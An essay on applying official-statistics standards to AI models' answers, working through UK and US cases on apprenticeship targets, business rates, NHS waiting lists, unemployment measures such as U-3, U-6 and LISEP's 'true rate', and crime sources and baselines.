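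The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics*, published on October 29, 2025, starts with questions to ask before quoting a figure. Can the public see the source? Does the figure have limitations or context that affect how people should read it? Could someone misuse it out of context? Would expert help be useful?

The guidance warns that the most recent figure can mislead on its own if it doesn't represent the longer trend. It also suggests that writers pick the one sentence a journalist would quote and check that it wouldn't mislead by itself. If writers expect a particular misreading, they can "pre-bunk" it by correcting it in advance.

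The guidance calls for "key" context but doesn't define "key". A fairly good definition comes from the rule that context is material if it would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

### The Welsh apprenticeships target

In June 2024 the Welsh Government cut its target for new apprenticeships from 125,000 to 100,000 for that term of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. In February 2026, three months before an election, it announced that it had delivered more than 100,000.

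Medr, the Welsh body that publishes the figures, counts apprenticeship starts in two ways. Its "rigorous" measure, which leaves out people who withdraw in the first eight weeks or transfer to other learning, was 92,800 on February 26. The count of everyone who started was 101,760. The government's press release did not make clear which measure it used. Young (2026), the interim chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to the first minister that the government had used the rigorous measure in its earlier reports, and that the claim in the press release could look like cherry-picking.

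The Welsh Government defended its choice, and a second letter, *Penny Young to Julie James MS*, was softer. Young accepted that both measures go through the same quality checks and have appropriate uses. But she urged ministers to state which measure they are using and why, taking into account what people would expect from earlier statements.

The second letter is the better guide for an assistant. The problem was the unannounced switch, and the larger number would have been fine with an explanation. Asked whether Wales had met its target by late February 2026, an assistant could write:

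The number of apprenticeships reached the 100,000 target only if the count includes everyone who started one, which gives 101,760. The measure the Welsh Government had previously used gives 92,800 because it leaves out people who withdrew within eight weeks or transferred to other learning.

Neither measure counts completed apprenticeships, which is what some people would take "delivered" to mean. An assistant should therefore write "started", whichever number it uses.

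### Business rates

Business rates are a British tax on commercial property. The bill is roughly the property's official rental value (its rateable value) multiplied by a tax rate (the multiplier), minus any reliefs. In her November 2025 budget speech, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised "the lowest rates since 1991" for more than 750,000 properties in retail, hospitality and leisure.

After three Conservative MPs complained, *Penny Young to Sir James Cleverly MP Andrew Griffith MP* (2026) found that only the multiplier for small properties in these sectors was the lowest since 1991, and that many businesses would probably pay more tax anyway.

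In 2025–26 the small business multiplier was 49.9p in the pound, according to Sanderson Weatherall's *Budget update November 2025* (2025), so a pub with a rateable value of £20,000 had a bill of £9,980 before relief. A temporary 40% relief reduced this to £5,988. In April 2026 a new multiplier of 38.2p replaced that relief, according to TaxAssist Accountants' *Changes to business rates announced in the Budget 2025*. Even if the pub's rateable value stayed the same, its bill rose 28% to £7,640, although a separate transitional relief may have limited the increase.

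Much of the fall in the multiplier came from the government's revaluation of commercial property, not from a tax cut. The revaluation lowered the general small business multiplier to 43.2p, and only the last 5p of the fall was a discount for these sectors.

Young praised a Treasury factsheet that said the lower rate "isn't big enough to offset" the new valuations and the end of the relief. So the government had published a fair account as well as the speech, a shorter version that left out what most pub owners would want to know. An assistant that retrieved only the speech would repeat the omission.

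### NHS waiting times

During the spring 2026 election campaigns in Scotland and Wales, politicians made claims that were harder to check. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement* (2026) quotes an April 12 version of Wes Streeting's claim about two-year waits, which puts Scotland's number at almost 30 times England's. The same day, the Scottish Labour leader put the numbers at 5,000 for Scotland and 300 for England, a ratio of about 17.

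OSR's more basic objection was that each UK nation runs its own health service, with its own policies and data systems, and the nations' waiting lists don't cover the same things. The Welsh figures, for example, include some treatment not led by consultants (senior hospital doctors), which England's headline measure leaves out.

OSR also criticized Reform's Welsh manifesto for stating that about one in four people in Wales were waiting for an appointment, and a Scottish Labour MP for a similar claim about a sixth of Scots. Both had divided the number of waits by the population, but one person can be waiting for several treatments.

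Some comparisons between UK nations are useful. Young (2026), in *Letter from Penny Young to Michael Marra MSP*, passed on advice from the Office for National Statistics that it can help to compare trends in England with trends in Wales, and trends in Scotland with trends in Northern Ireland. Figures for waits at major emergency departments are broadly comparable across England, Scotland and Wales, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health statistics in Scotland*. If a user asks whether the NHS is doing worse in Scotland than in England, an assistant can explain why the figures for two-year waits don't answer the question and offer the emergency figures instead.

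The episode also suggests that public letters have a limited effect. OSR commented on similar comparisons in January and March, but senior politicians still made them in April. When another MP complained about statements in Parliament, Young (2026) replied that OSR planned no further public action because the statements came before its April guidance. A regulator's correction arrives after people have heard the claim, and many will never see it, whereas an assistant can put the missing context in the same answer as the figure.

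### Rules an assistant can adopt with little change

An assistant that recalls a figure from training can't have the release open in front of it, as a press officer can, so it should name the agency it thinks produced the figure and admit that it hasn't checked. If it retrieved the figure, it can link to the page and give the date. If it calculated the number, like the pub's 28% increase, it should show the steps. Users can then check the number, which is also the purpose of the rule on unpublished figures.

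Defining the measure often takes only a few words, such as "counting everyone who started". When a politician claims to have met a target, the assistant should also check how the government previously measured progress.

**Stating limits.** The UK Code warns against giving too little information or too much, so caveats shouldn't take up a whole paragraph. Estimates from models need particular care. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Public confidence and use of statistics* reports that the regulator intervened over the UK Covid-19 Inquiry because a modelled estimate lacked sufficient caveats. The labels in Directive 3 are a brief way to state limits. "The first estimate was 3.4%" is barely longer than "growth was 3.4%", and it shows the user that the number may change.

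**Using the latest and most reliable figures.** The latest figures can be different from the most reliable ones. Welsh ministers relied on management information, which organizations collect to run their services, because it was more up to date than the official statistics. An assistant should normally start with the official figure and mention a more recent one if it would change the answer.

Users paste single sentences into posts and group chats, so a model should check whether the sentence they are likely to quote would mislead on its own. "Small pubs now pay the lowest tax rate since 1991" would mislead many readers, even if the next sentence explained the relief. "The tax rate for small pubs fell, but many pubs' bills rose" would still be clear when quoted alone.

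### Rules that change or drop out

Statistical agencies fix their release dates in advance so that governments can't hurry out good news or delay bad news, and UK agencies normally publish at 9:30 a.m. These rules don't apply to an assistant, which answers whenever someone asks and has no unpublished figures to guard. The rules on early access and on protecting survey respondents don't apply either. An assistant can still use the release calendar to tell a user that new figures are due on Friday. Until then, it shouldn't treat a politician's hint about them as a statistic.

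Equal treatment is harder for an assistant than for a statistical agency, because an assistant doesn't publish a single release for everyone. It has to give the same central figures to a user who sounds conservative and one who sounds liberal, though one may want more detail. Independence is also different for an assistant, because pressure can come from the wording of a question or from the developer's commercial interests. Developers' own neutrality rules need to cover those interests too.

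For an assistant, the right to comment on misuse becomes something closer to a duty. The UK Code already goes further than the UN by requiring producers to challenge notable misuse of their statistics or report it to OSR. An agency usually defends only its own figures, while an assistant encounters claims about every agency's figures, often in requests for help. If a user wants a speech praising Wales for "100,000 apprenticeships delivered", the assistant should point out the other measure and then help with an accurate version. It should do the same for a speech attacking the Welsh Government for "missing its target", which has the same flaw in reverse.

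A statistical agency can post a correction where the next visitor will see it, but an assistant usually cannot reach someone to whom it gave a wrong or outdated figure last week. Dates and sources therefore matter more in an assistant's answers, because they let the user notice a later revision.

An assistant cannot ask a government statistician for advice before it replies, but it can read what statisticians have written, such as the guidance on comparing health data between UK nations. Its developer could also pay statisticians to review its answers to common questions.

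### Explaining why a figure moved

Statistical agencies leave policy to others and are often cautious about causes, though their rules are less strict about causes than that caution suggests. A passage that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics reproduces separates statistics and "their accompanying explanation and analysis" from "policy-oriented comment" by the officials responsible for policy. Directive 3 also exempts designated agency staff from the delay on comment so that they can give technical explanations immediately.

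An assistant can't give only the figure, because the user's next question is often "why?" and the assistant can't leave the answer to a minister half an hour later. Arithmetic can answer some of these questions. The pub's bill rose because the 40% relief ended and the lower multiplier didn't make up for it. An assistant can state that as plainly as it states the bill.

The figures alone can't show whether government policy shortened NHS waits. OSR's April statement warns that changes in waiting lists can reflect capacity, policy, the population's needs and the lasting effects of the pandemic. The assistant needs research that tries to separate these causes, and it should name the researchers and mention any serious disagreement. If it finds no such research, it should tell the user that the cause is uncertain rather than credit or blame whoever was in office when the figure moved.

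Whether the government should have ended the relief is a policy question. An assistant can describe who gained and who lost, and set out the main arguments, but it shouldn't present a verdict as though it came from the statistics.

The thirty-minute delay suggests a way to organize such answers. Directive 3 separates the figure from the politics in time, and an assistant can separate them on the page:

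> The tax rate for small pubs in England fell from 49.9p to 38.2p in April 2026, but many pubs' bills rose, mainly because a 40% relief ended and property valuations went up. The government points to the lower rate and the transitional help it offered, while critics blame it for ending the relief.

A user who disagrees with the government or its critics can still rely on the first two sentences.

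## Choosing the measure: unemployment

The unemployment rate generally counts people without a job only if they are looking for one, though it is often mistaken for the share of all adults without a job. In the United States in October 2026, the unemployment rate was 4.1%, while about 41% of people aged 16 and over had no job. Many of those the rate left out were retired, studying, ill or caring for someone.

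The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts each adult into one of three groups. It counts people as employed if, in the survey week, they did at least an hour of paid work or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. People who were off sick, on vacation or on strike also count as employed. People without work count as unemployed if they are available for work and looking for it, or waiting to return from a layoff. Everyone else is outside the labor force.

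BLS calculates three rates from the sizes of these groups. The table applies the formulas to an imaginary town of 100 adults, in which 60 work, 4 are looking for work and 36 do neither. Two of the four then stop looking.

| Rate | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Unemployed ÷ labor force (employed plus unemployed) | 4/64 = 6.25% | 2/62 = 3.2% |
| Participation rate | Labor force ÷ adult population | 64/100 = 64% | 62/100 = 62% |
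| Employment rate | Employed ÷ adult population | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |

The unemployment rate almost halves, though nobody found a job. If four of the 36 had started looking for work instead, the rate would have risen to 8/68, or 11.8%, without anyone losing a job.

Something like both cases happened in the autumn of 2026. In September, US unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.2%, although the household survey showed 406,000 more people in work and the employment rate rose from 59.1% to 59.2%. In November, unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but the employment rate stayed at 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that participation slipped to 61.8%. Rainey wrote that unemployment had fallen for "the wrong reason", because people had left the labor force.

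That is a fair description of November, but changes this small could be sampling error, and the figures look different over a longer period. Between July and November, the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% while the employment rate rose from 58.9% to 59.3%. People leaving the labor force can't explain that improvement, because participation also rose.

The published labor force figures fall by 1 million over the year, from 171.5 million in November 2025 to 170.5 million a year later, but this is also weak evidence that the labor force actually shrank. Monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put nearly all of the drop between December and January. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that BLS adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, which can create a sudden jump or fall. An experimental BLS series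 that does adjust the earlier months shows the labor force growing by 337,000, though Berger warns that the next population estimates could change this again. Until then, an assistant shouldn't use the 1 million drop as evidence that Americans are giving up on work.

### The six American measures

The employment rate doesn't distinguish a retiree who doesn't want a job from someone who has given up looking for one. It also counts a person who works ten hours a week and wants forty the same as a full-time worker. BLS publishes other measures that help with both problems. According to *Measures of labor underutilization from the Current Population Survey*, BLS introduced a set of measures, U-1 to U-7, in the 1970s, partly because some people were dissatisfied with the official unemployment rate. It replaced them with U-1 to U-6 in 1995, after redesigning the household survey.

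The official unemployment rate is U-3, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) leads with in its monthly release. The table gives all six BLS measures, U-1 through U-6, for October 2026, beside the November 2025 figures from *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2025).

| Measure | Whom it includes | Nov. 2025 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for at least 15 weeks | 1.8% | 1.9% |
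| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| U-3 | Everyone who is unemployed | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year, but not in the past four weeks | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work | 8.7% | 7.9% |

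U-6 for October covers 7.1 million unemployed people, 1.6 million who had stopped looking within the past year, and 4.8 million part-timers who wanted full-time work. BLS divides the total, 13.5 million, by the labor force plus the 1.6 million, or 172.3 million in all, to get 7.9%. More than a third of the people counted in U-6 have a job.

Even U-6 leaves out some people who want a job. About 6.0 million people outside the labor force said in the survey that they wanted one. About 4.4 million of them appear in none of the six measures, because they hadn't looked for work in the past year or weren't available to start.

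U-6 is always higher than U-3 because it includes the same people and more, but the two usually move together. Over the eleven months in the table, U-3 fell by 0.5 percentage points and U-6 by 0.8. The number of part-timers who want full-time work then fell by another 8% in November, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). U-6 therefore gives little support to the claim that the job market got worse in 2026, although its level looks bad.

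U-1 did not improve over the same period. Berger found that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less. As they found jobs or stopped looking, the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks rose, reaching 28.0% in November, the highest since December 2021. Berger considers this kind of figure a false signal of a weakening job market. That seems right, because the share can rise without more people becoming long-term unemployed. Still, people who have been out of work for months have gained little from the improvement. An assistant can avoid exaggerating the market's weakness or overlooking these people by giving the number of long-term unemployed (2.0 million in October) along with their share.

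### Jobs, workers and benefit claims

The household survey counts people and the employer survey counts jobs, so they can disagree even if both are accurate. If a driver leaves a delivery company to work for himself, the employer survey counts one fewer job, while the household survey still counts him as employed. A worker who spends a whole pay period on unpaid leave is counted as employed in the household survey but isn't counted in the employer survey.

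The differences in coverage involve millions of people. In October 2026, 8.8 million Americans had more than one job, and 9.4 million worked for themselves without incorporating. The household survey counted 163.6 million employed people, and the employer survey counted 159.3 million jobs.

Unemployment can also stay low despite weak job growth, because the economy needs fewer new jobs when the number of people looking for work barely grows. Xinhua quotes the economist Dean Baker, who pointed out that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months. Baker argued that, with net immigration near zero, most estimates suggest this is enough to stop unemployment from rising.

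In November 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 64,000 jobs and an unemployment rate of 4.6%. A year later it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs and an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Which month looks better depends on whether a commentator looks at job growth or unemployment. An assistant should use the employer survey if someone asks how many jobs the economy added, and the household survey if they ask how many people are out of work or self-employed.

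In the UK, people more often confuse unemployment with claims for benefits. The Office for National Statistics bases its unemployment rate on a household survey, and counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks. The claimant count comes from administrative records and covers people who receive Jobseeker's Allowance and people on Universal Credit who must look for work as a condition of payment.

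Someone who loses a job but can't claim benefits because their partner earns too much will be in the survey figure but not the claimant count. Someone with a few hours of low-paid work may be in the claimant count, although the survey would class them as employed. The government can also change the claimant count by changing the rules. Universal Credit requires a wider range of people to look for work than the benefits it replaced, so the count can rise even if no more people are out of work. An assistant should always call this figure "the claimant count", not "unemployment", whichever of the two is higher.

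Comparisons between countries need similar care. The UK's headline employment rate covers people aged 16 to 64, while the US rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, including retirees. This is largely why the UK rate looks much higher.

### "The real unemployment rate is much higher"

People who make this claim usually mean U-6 or a figure from the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity (LISEP), a research organization chaired by Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator.

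People who say the "real" unemployment rate is higher than the headline rate, U-3, may mean U-6. If so, they are right that a broader official measure is nearly twice as high, at 7.9%. But the word "real" suggests that U-3 is fake or that the government is hiding the truth, when BLS publishes both measures in the same release. Calling U-6 "the unemployment rate" could also mislead readers into thinking that 7.9% of the labor force had no job. It would be accurate to describe the people U-6 counts as "unemployed or underemployed".

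LISEP's *True Rate of Unemployment* is much broader. It counts as "functionally unemployed" anyone in the labor force who has no job, wants full-time work but can't find it, or earns less than $26,000 a year before tax, in 2025 dollars. *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, LISEP put the rate at 23.5%.

A person who works 40 hours a week all year at $12 an hour earns $24,960. BLS counts that person as employed, and so would nearly everyone else, but LISEP's definition makes them functionally unemployed. Since only about 4% of the labor force had no job and was looking for one, roughly four in five of the people in LISEP's figure must have been working. The measure also seems to leave out discouraged workers, because it is a percentage of the labor force and they are outside it. (LISEP publishes another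 version as a share of the population.)

The history of LISEP's "true rate" of unemployment also suggests that it mostly measures something other than joblessness. LISEP's *Ludwig Institute Launches New Economic Indicator* (2020) gave a true rate of 26.1% for September 2020, when the official rate was 7.9%. By the autumn of 2026, the official rate had fallen by almost half and LISEP's by only a tenth. Low pay and short hours probably explain most of the difference, because they change more slowly than layoffs.

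Ludwig has a serious argument for counting this way. In his view, about a quarter of the workforce can't get a full-time job at a living wage even when the economy appears healthy, so policymakers who rely on the unemployment rate think workers are doing better than they are. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took the low official rate as a sign that the economy was at or near full employment and had turned their attention to inflation.

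Ludwig is right that the unemployment rate can't show whether workers earn enough to live on. That is a reason to report low pay alongside unemployment, but not to count a full-time cashier as unemployed. LISEP itself called the official 7.9% "accurate but misleading" in 2020. If the test is whether the wider evidence supports the claim, the official rate is misleading as evidence that workers are well paid, but not as a measure of how many people are looking for work.

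LISEP's measure also isn't evidence that the official figures are wrong, because LISEP calculates its rate from BLS data. A Liberty Nation article cited the measure while dismissing "flawed government statistics", but if the government's survey were unreliable, LISEP's rate would be too.

Other researchers use "real" for yet another quantity. *The Real U.S. Unemployment Rate Is Twice the Official Rate* (2019) gives each part-time worker a weight of 62.5%, because part-timers work about that share of full-time hours. By this measure, unemployment averaged 10.1% from 1994 to 2019, compared with an official average of 5.7%. A user who has heard about "the real rate" could therefore have any of several numbers in mind.

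In late November 2026, an assistant could have answered a question about the real unemployment rate like this:

> The official US rate was 4.1% in October. A broader official measure was 7.9%. It adds people who want a job but haven't looked recently, and part-timers who want full-time work. The "true rate" of 23.5% also includes people who have jobs but earn less than about $26,000 a year.

If the user hadn't seen the 23.5%, the assistant could leave out the last sentence. If the user wanted a post saying that "nearly a quarter of Americans are unemployed", the assistant should suggest "nearly a quarter of the US labor force is out of work, short of hours or on low pay", which is accurate and keeps the user's political point.

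### Answering a vague question

Few people specify a measure when they ask about the economy, and many measures could fit the question. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), starts with a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 countries. The slides list 20 possible sources and 11 indicators, including two versions of the US consumer price index. Not every source publishes every indicator, so there are fewer than 220 combinations. The request also doesn't specify dates, which adds further choices.

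A wrong choice can be hard to notice. In another of Tebrake's examples, an AI system gave a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's database had 123.3 for gross debt and 97.6 for net debt. The AI's figure matched neither, but it lay between them and looked plausible. The IMF's solution, StatGPT, uses structured queries, but it still has to pick the right series.

An assistant could always give the headline measure, ask the user which measure they mean, or give the headline measure and add another when it would change the answer.

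If an assistant always gives the headline rate, everyone gets the same number, and the assistant has no opportunity to pick a measure that suits one party. The headline measure is also well tested. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it has thoroughly reviewed and validated the official concept of unemployment since 1940, and it offers the other five measures to users who want a narrower or broader definition. But in the imaginary town, the assistant would report only that unemployment had almost halved, and the user would probably conclude that people had found work.

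Asking the user which measure they want avoids guessing, but most people don't know the difference between U-3 and U-6 and only want to know how things are going. The question would delay their answer and leave them to do the assistant's job. People who know the difference may choose whichever number helps their side. Asking works better when the options lead to very different answers and the user can easily choose between them. For example, an assistant could ask which country the user means, or whether someone making a chart wants to count people or jobs.

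The best default seems to be giving everyone the headline rate and adding another measure when it matters. This follows the rule about including material context. However, the assistant has to judge what matters, and that judgment could be slanted. Developers can limit the risk by deciding in advance which questions call for which measures.

| Question | Lead with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unemployment rate? | U-3 | Nothing |
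| Did the job market improve last month? | U-3 | The employment rate and the change in jobs, if they point in a different direction |
| Can people get as much work as they want? | U-3 | U-6 |
| How many jobs did the economy add? | The employer survey | The household survey, if the user is interested in self-employment |
| Do people earn enough to live on? | A measure of pay | Unemployment only if the user asks about it |

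These rules must apply whether they help or hurt the government. The employment rate makes November 2026 look less impressive than the fall in unemployment suggests, and September look better than the rise in unemployment suggests. An assistant that mentioned the employment rate only in November would be following the rule only when it hurt the government.

For November, an assistant could write:

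> The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but the share of adults with a job stayed at 59.3% and employers cut 6,000 jobs. Changes this small are weak evidence about the job market on their own.

If the user asked about the job market in general, the assistant should use a longer period. The employment rate had risen since July, and a reader who saw only November's figures would miss that.

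### Changing measures with the party in office

In November 2024, when Joe Biden was president, BLS reported U-3 at 4.2% and U-6 at 7.7%. In October 2026, under Donald Trump, it reported U-3 at 4.1% and U-6 at 7.9%. Neither measure had changed much. But a critic of Trump could compare the earlier U-3 with the later U-6 and claim that unemployment had risen from 4.2% to 7.9%. A supporter could compare the earlier U-6 with the later U-3 and claim that it had fallen from 7.7% to 4.1%.

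An assistant could mislead people in the same way across separate answers if it used U-3 for questions about Biden's record and U-6 for questions about Trump's, or the other way around. Each answer would be correct, but a user who asked about both presidents on different days would wrongly conclude that unemployment had changed by almost four percentage points.

Developers can detect this fault more easily than many other kinds of slant, because they don't need to agree on which measure is best. They can ask the assistant about unemployment in a range of months under each party, keep the wording the same except for the date and the president's name, and record which measure it gives first. If the assistant leads with U-6 in 15 of 20 answers about one party's presidents and 3 of 20 about the other's, it is treating the parties inconsistently.

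Reviewers should also record what the assistant adds. An assistant could lead with U-3 every time but mention U-6, or people who have stopped looking for work, mainly when one party is in office. Some differences would be legitimate, because the employment rate contradicts the unemployment rate only in some months. Reviewers can check whether they are by applying the assistant's own rules to each month's data and working out which additions it should have made. They can run the same check on its answers to users who sound conservative or liberal.

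An assistant that led with U-6 for every president would pass this test. It would need to explain this unusual choice, and it would make every government's record look worse than the headline rate does, but it wouldn't be favoring either party.

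## Choosing the source and the starting date: crime

American crime figures come from police records and from surveys that ask people whether they have been victims. These can move in opposite directions, whereas the unemployment measures come from one agency and usually move together. An assistant has to choose a source for crime figures and a baseline, the date or period with which it compares the latest figure. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats made opposite claims about violent crime, largely because they had chosen different sources and baselines.

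### Police records and victim surveys

A crime enters police records only if the police learn of it and write it down. In the United States, local police forces voluntarily send their records to the FBI, which estimates figures for those that don't. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) draws on data from 17,075 agencies, which serve 96.2% of the population covered by its program. The FBI defines violent crime as murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault (a serious attack, often with a weapon).

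The National Crime Victimization Survey covers crimes whether or not anyone told the police, so it includes many that police records miss. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), asking people aged 12 and over about the previous six months. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) reports that police learned of 57% of aggravated assaults in 2023 and only 41% of simple assaults, which are less serious.

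The survey's main weakness is sampling error, because few of the people interviewed have been victims of violence. Lauritsen and Lopez put the 2023 rate of serious violence that victims reported to police at 3.8 per 1,000 people, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.9 to 4.7. Many people also decline to take part. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that only 53% of eligible households completed interviews in 2025. The government shutdown also prevented interviews that October and November.

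England and Wales have a similar pair of sources. The table's British rows draw on guidance from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| Source | What it leaves out | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| FBI data | Crimes the police never hear about | Murder, and crime in a particular city |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Murder, children under 12, homeless people, people in institutions, crimes against businesses | Crimes that victims often don't report, such as simple assault |
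| Police recorded crime, England and Wales | Crimes that nobody reports or that police don't record | Homicide, robbery, offenses involving weapons |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | Homicide, children under 16, tourists, people in care homes, student halls and prisons, crimes against businesses | Long-term trends in violence, theft, criminal damage and fraud |

Crime in England and Wales can appear to rise or fall depending on whether the figures come from police records or the Crime Survey. Police recorded 3.9 million offenses in 2015/16 and 5.24 million in 2025, excluding fraud and computer misuse, according to Sky News' *Knife crime in England and Wales drops by 10%, data shows* (2026). That is a rise of about 34%. Over roughly the same decade, the Crime Survey shows violence falling by 36%, theft by 27% and criminal damage by 46%.

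An assistant should use the survey for the long-term trend in most common crimes, because its methods have stayed comparable since 1981. Presenting the police figures as an equally good answer would be false balance. ONS attributes the rise in those figures largely to better recording, and considers them a better guide to police activity than to crime trends. The Office for Statistics Regulation withdrew their accreditation in 2014.

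For robbery, ONS prefers the police figures because the survey includes too few victims for a steady estimate. Police-recorded robbery rose 10% in the year to June 2026, but robbery of personal property fell 7%. The increase came from robberies of businesses, which rose 67%, mostly because police received clearer instructions in April 2025 to record a theft as a robbery if the thief threatens a shop worker. If a user asks whether muggings are increasing, an assistant should give the figure for robbery of personal property, rather than the total.

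### Did violent crime rise or fall in 2022?

In autumn 2023, the two American sources showed violent crime moving in opposite directions in 2022. The FBI reported that the rate had fallen from 377.6 to 369.8 per 100,000 people (Gest, 2023, *National Murder Decline Tops A 2022 Drop In Violent Offenses*). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2022* (2023) showed a large rise. A year later, the FBI's revised data also showed a rise for 2022.

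| Source | Published | Change from 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, violent crime rate | October 2023 | −2.1% |
| Victim survey, all nonfatal violence | September 2023 | +42% (16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people) |
| Victim survey, excluding simple assault | September 2023 | +75% (5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people) |
| FBI, revised rate | September 2024 | +4.5% |

Part of the gap between the FBI's figures and the survey's may reflect a real drop in the share of crimes that victims report to police. *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?* (Rosenfeld and Lauritsen, 2023) points out that victims reported 50% of aggravated assaults to police in 2022, down from 61% in 2021. When that share falls, recorded crime can fall while actual crime rises.

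Timing explains another part. The survey's annual figures cover crimes that people described in that year's interviews, and someone interviewed in January 2022 was mostly describing 2021. Lauritsen and Lopez sorted serious violence by the date of the crime, which raised the 2021 rate from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000. So some of the survey's apparent surge in 2022 happened in the second half of 2021.

The FBI's revision, by contrast, resulted from missing data. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting data in its older format, and many police departments, including New York's and Los Angeles's, hadn't yet switched to the new one. The agencies that reported covered only about 65% of the population, compared with 95% or more in 2020 and 2022. The FBI later lowered its 2021 estimate, which made 2022 look worse by comparison.

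*Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024), an article by FactCheck.org, describes a misreading of the FBI's revised murder counts. The FBI raised its 2022 count by 625 and cut its 2021 count by 1,074. Some social media users added the two changes together and claimed that the FBI had "found" 1,699 more murders in 2022. House Republicans used the same number and wrote that there had been 80,029 more violent crimes in 2022 than in 2021. That figure seems to come from the same mistaken addition, because the FBI raised its 2022 total by only about 24,000.

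Neither −2.1% nor +4.5% is very reliable, because both depend on the 2021 estimate. The crime analyst Jeff Asher argued in October 2024 that people should ignore that estimate, and the FBI now warns in a footnote that 2021 is not comparable with other years. Comparing 2022 with 2020 avoids the problem. The four offense rates in the FBI's August 2026 report add up to 389.2 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2020 and 389.5 in 2022, which is no real change. The data available during the 2024 campaign showed a fall over those two years.

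If a user asks what happened to violent crime in 2022, an assistant could write:

The official sources conflict. A survey of victims showed crime rising sharply from 2021, back to about its pre-pandemic level. The FBI first reported a 2% fall and later a 4.5% rise, but too few police departments submitted 2021 data for either figure to be reliable.

### How each side used the figures

Democrats generally relied on FBI data. In May 2024, President Biden said that violent crime was "near a record 50-year low". Jacobson (2024) rated this true for the fact-checker PolitiFact in *Joe Biden is correct that violent crime is near a 50-year low*, because only 2014 and 2019 had lower rates than 2022 in the data available then. Later revisions have weakened the claim. In the FBI's current figures, violent crime was lower than in 2022 in six of the seven years from 2013 to 2019.

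Republicans preferred the survey. The RNC's *Biden Crime Spin Is Exactly That* (2024) called it much more accurate and complained that a third of police departments had stopped reporting to the FBI in 2022. The departments that did report that year covered about 95% of the population, so the complaint applies much better to 2021.

In August 2024, Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris had "presided over a 43% increase in violent crime". The number was right, since the survey rate rose from 16.4 per 1,000 people in 2020 to 23.5 in 2022. But the 2020 rate was the lowest in 30 years, because the pandemic had disrupted normal life, and the 2022 rate was close to that of 2018. PolitiFact's *Donald Trump said violent crime spiked 43% under Biden-Harris* rated the claim mostly false, though "accurate but misleading" would describe it better.

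In the next survey, the rate for 2023 was 22.5. House Republicans compared this with 2020 and wrote that violent crime was up 37%. Fortune (2024) reported that the 2023 rate was not statistically different from the rate in 2019, when Trump was president, so the large rise depended on starting the comparison in 2020 rather than a year earlier.

After the FBI's revision, House Republicans accused the bureau of intentionally misleading the public. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organization, found no evidence of political interference, according to FactCheck.org. He also thought the FBI should have handled the revision much better, which seems fair, because its press release didn't mention the change.

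### One murder rate, several starting dates

Murder is the best crime for testing baselines because the police figures are reliable. Lauritsen and Lopez note that these figures agree well with public health records. The FBI reported a murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people for 2025, the latest full year. The table compares that rate, and the 2023 rate of 6.0, with the rates in several earlier years.

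| Baseline | Rate then | Change to 2023 | Change to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 6.6 in 2022, 5.1 in 2024 | −9% | −18.5% |
| 2019, before the pandemic | 5.0 | +20% | −18% |
| 2020, the pandemic peak | 6.6 | −9% | −38% |
| 1991, the early-1990s peak | 9.8 | −39% | −58% |

(The rate for 1991 fits the comparison on OpenCrime, a crime data site, which puts the 2010 rate of 4.8 at 51% below the 1991 peak. The FBI calculated the 18.5% from unrounded rates.)

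In 2025 the murder rate was lower than every baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only how large the fall looks. In 2023 the choice determined whether murder seemed to have risen or fallen. A Democrat could say that murder had fallen 9% since 2020, and a Republican could say that it was 20% higher than in 2019.

Each baseline supports a narrow claim. Comparing with the previous year shows whether murder is rising or falling now, but not whether the rate is high. Comparing with 2019 shows whether the pandemic increase has gone away. Starting at the 2020 peak shows how far the rate has come down, and will make almost anyone in office afterwards look good. Starting in the early 1990s shows that Americans are much less likely to be murdered than they were a generation ago, but this is little evidence of how any recent government has performed.

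No starting year always favors one party. In 2020, murder was at a peak, while other violence, as measured by the victim survey, was at a low. A 2020 baseline therefore made Biden's record look good on murder and bad on other violence.

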